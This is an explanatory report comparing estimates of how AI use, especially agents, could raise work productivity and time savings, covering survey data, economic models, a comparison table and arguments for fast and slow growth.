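Anthropic's *Labor market impacts*, by Maxim Massenkoff and Peter McCrory (2026), compares the tasks that a language model could in theory do with those for which people use Claude at work. In computer and mathematical jobs, a model could in theory do 94 percent of the tasks, and people used Claude for 33 percent. In office and administrative jobs, the theoretical share was 90 percent. Thirty percent of workers, including cooks, bartenders and lifeguards, had jobs whose tasks hardly appeared in Claude's data.

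The 61-point gap in computing does not measure unused capacity, because the theoretical figure ignores the costs of using AI. That figure comes from the exposure scores of Eloundou and colleagues, with half credit for tasks that would require additional software. Eloundou and colleagues counted authorizing drug refills as fully exposed, for example, but Massenkoff and McCrory never saw anyone use Claude for it. Massenkoff and McCrory suggest that such tasks may be slow to change because of legal limits, software requirements and the need for a person to check the result.

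The observed share understates total AI use because it leaves out every AI except Claude. It also gives half weight to tasks where Claude helps a person and full weight to those it automates, which suits a study of job losses better than a study of productivity. Some of the 30 percent with no coverage do use AI at work. In the RPS, 11.3 percent of fast food workers and 13.8 percent of janitors used it for their jobs.

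#### The highest estimate

The largest figure comes from economists who don't work for an AI company. In their November 2025 slides, Bick and colleagues divide every job into "generic" work that AI can do and "nuanced" work that it can't. In their model, people use AI if it does the generic work better than they do. When the model is fitted to the 2025 survey answers, AI raises productivity by 2.0 percent.

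They then tried a possible future. They set the generic share of each occupation equal to its exposure score and made AI twice as productive at that work as a typical person. In that case 90.8 percent of workers use AI, they spend 34 percent of their time on it, and productivity rises by 27.2 percent. In a model of this kind, doubling the productivity of 34 percent of the work multiplies output by about

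2^0.34 = 1.27

The slides label these results as very preliminary, and the estimate applies only if AI use catches up with the exposure scores. But it could be too low, because in the model a person always has to operate the AI, and agents may change that.

The table compares the estimates. It has one column for when firms add equipment and buildings as workers become more productive and one for when they don't, because output rises more when they do. A dash means there is no comparable figure.

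| Estimate | Work done with AI (%) | Gain while using AI (%) | Total gain, capital fixed (%) | Total gain, capital grows too (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu, ten years | 4.6 | 27 | 0.66 | – |
| Everyone, today's depth | 13 | 40 | 3.0 | 5.2 |
| Everyone, double today's depth | 26 | 40 | 5.9 | 10.4 |
| Anthropic, January 2026, ten years | – | – | – | about 10 |
| Anthropic, November 2025, ten years | about 11 | 400 | about 11 | about 20 |
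| *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, ten years | about 20 | 175 | 20 | – |
| Bick and colleagues, possible future | 34 | 100 | about 16 | 27 |

All of these except Acemoglu's describe an economy in which people use AI wherever it helps. Adoption may stop well short of that, and none of these is a forecast for a given year.

### Agents and hours of use

In all the scenarios at the start of this section, time savings grow because people use AI for more hours. Agents could save more time without more hours of use, since they work while the person who gave them a task does something else. Suppose adoption stayed at 40.5 percent and users spent half as much time with AI as they do now, but each hour of use saved four hours instead of 0.4. AI would save the equivalent of 10.6 percent of working hours while assisting only 2.7 percent of them. That is about the same saving as in the scenario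 where everyone uses AI for a quarter of the week, but it takes only about a tenth of the hours of use.

Some AI use already involves little back-and-forth. According to Anthropic's *Economic Index June 2026 report* (2026), people who write a blog post or article with Claude in a chat typically go back and forth with it 13 times. In Claude Code, the company's agent for programming and other computer work, they typically give a single instruction. About two thirds of Claude's additional independence in Claude Code comes from people delegating more of the work on the same tasks, rather than from their using it for different tasks.

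People stay more involved in higher-paid work. In chats about tasks from the best-paid third of occupations, users exchanged about one and a half times as many messages with Claude as in chats about tasks from the worst-paid third, and Claude wrote longer replies. If this pattern holds for agents, hours of use will fall first for routine work and remain high for work where mistakes have serious consequences.

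Researchers would then need something better than assisted hours. One candidate is the time savings factor in METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026):

time savings factor = estimated time without AI ÷ estimated time with AI

For the accountant described earlier, whose half hour with an agent replaced eight hours of work, the factor is 16. Unlike assisted hours, the factor reflects how much work the agent does per hour of the person's time, but it doesn't show the total. Someone who used an agent for one small job in a month could have the same factor as someone who used it all day. The factor also counts work that nobody would have done by hand, which can make it very large.

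Computing power isn't a good substitute either. Anthropic's June report found that tasks from higher-paid occupations tend to use more tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes. But chats about pharmacists' tasks used only about a twentieth as many tokens as chats about statistical assistants' tasks, even though pharmacists earn nearly three times as much.

The best replacement is probably the RPS's existing measure of time savings, since it also captures what agents do unattended. But a single job would put the accountant in the survey's top bracket, "more than four hours" a week. The survey should ask heavy users how many hours they saved and, separately, how much of the work they would have done without AI. Otherwise agents could save far more time than the published series records.

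### The case for fast growth

Agents are the main reason to expect time savings to grow much faster than they have. Axios' *AI agents are here for real this time* (2026) dates the shift to the beginning of 2026, when people outside software began letting agents manage their calendars, read their files and control their web browsers. It reports OpenAI data showing that people who aren't developers are the fastest-growing group of users of Codex, the company's coding agent. Fast growth is easier from a small base, though, and people still use Codex mostly for software. The data also come from a 0.1 percent sample of individual users who let OpenAI train on their requests. Still, one would expect to see this kind of spread early on if agents were going to matter for office work in general.

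Workers also save time more often when they hand over more of a task to AI. In Epoch AI's July 2026 survey, people reported that 37 percent of tasks took less time when AI helped with part of the work, compared with 53 percent when it did most or all of it. People may be handing over the tasks that AI does best, so other tasks might not show the same improvement.

Agents can handle increasingly long jobs. Anthropic's January report cites METR's measurements of the length of software task at which a model succeeds half the time, based on how long a person would need. That length was about two hours for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and about five for Claude Opus 4.5, both from autumn 2025. The equivalent in Claude's chat data was longer, about 19 hours, probably because users can correct the model along the way. The 19-hour figure is an extrapolation, however, and users choose tasks they expect to work.

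In Anthropic's spring 2026 survey of about 9,700 people who use Claude regularly, nearly six in ten thought AI would be able to do a larger share of their work in a year. Over a third expected it to be able to do most or nearly all of their tasks. These people are far from typical, since about 30 percent of them work in computing, compared with 4 percent of American workers. They were also predicting what AI will be able to do, and the history of exposure scores suggests that capability is a poor guide to what people will use AI for.

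### The case for slow growth

Survey data support a slower forecast. The share of work hours saved has been growing by roughly 0.4 percentage points a year. At that pace, it would reach 5.2 percent, the level expected if every worker used AI as much as current users do, in about 2034, and 10.4 percent in the late 2040s. It has barely grown since February 2026. The executives whom Yotzov and colleagues surveyed also made modest forecasts, of 1.4 percent over three years.

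Better agents won't necessarily change this quickly. Wharton's April 2026 guide to adopting agents argues that agents already work and that the main barriers are now psychological. People have to believe that an agent can do the job, trust it with sensitive information and give up some control. But some of this reluctance may be justified. Epoch AI found that about one in six tasks that people did with AI took longer than before, and the share was about the same whether AI did part of the task or nearly all of it. Some of those people may have been doing the task more thoroughly. If workers hold back because agents make mistakes, more reliable agents would help more than encouragement.

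Narayanan and Kapoor's argument that institutions change slowly also applies here. The J-curve does too, since firms that reorganize around agents may become less productive before they improve.

The deepest disagreement is about bottlenecks. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) summarizes the economist Jones's argument that "weak links", the essential tasks that AI can't speed up, will keep growth from accelerating as much as one might expect. Suppose AI did a share *s* of all work instantly and for nothing, and people moved into the remaining work, which took as long as before. If the economy needs all tasks in fixed proportions, output could rise by at most

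1 ÷ (1 − *s*) − 1

| Share of work AI does (%) | Largest possible rise in output (%) |
|---|---|
| 10 | 11 |
| 20 | 25 |
| 50 | 100 |
| 90 | 900 |

Even a perfect AI would therefore raise output by only a quarter if it did a fifth of the work. The gains become enormous only when little is left for people to do. *Bridging Distant Ideas* also describes a 2026 model in which growth can accelerate without limit despite bottlenecks, as long as AI takes over tasks fast enough. Both arguments can be correct because they make different assumptions about how quickly *s* rises. For now *s* is probably low, since Epoch AI found that AI rarely does all or nearly all of a task.
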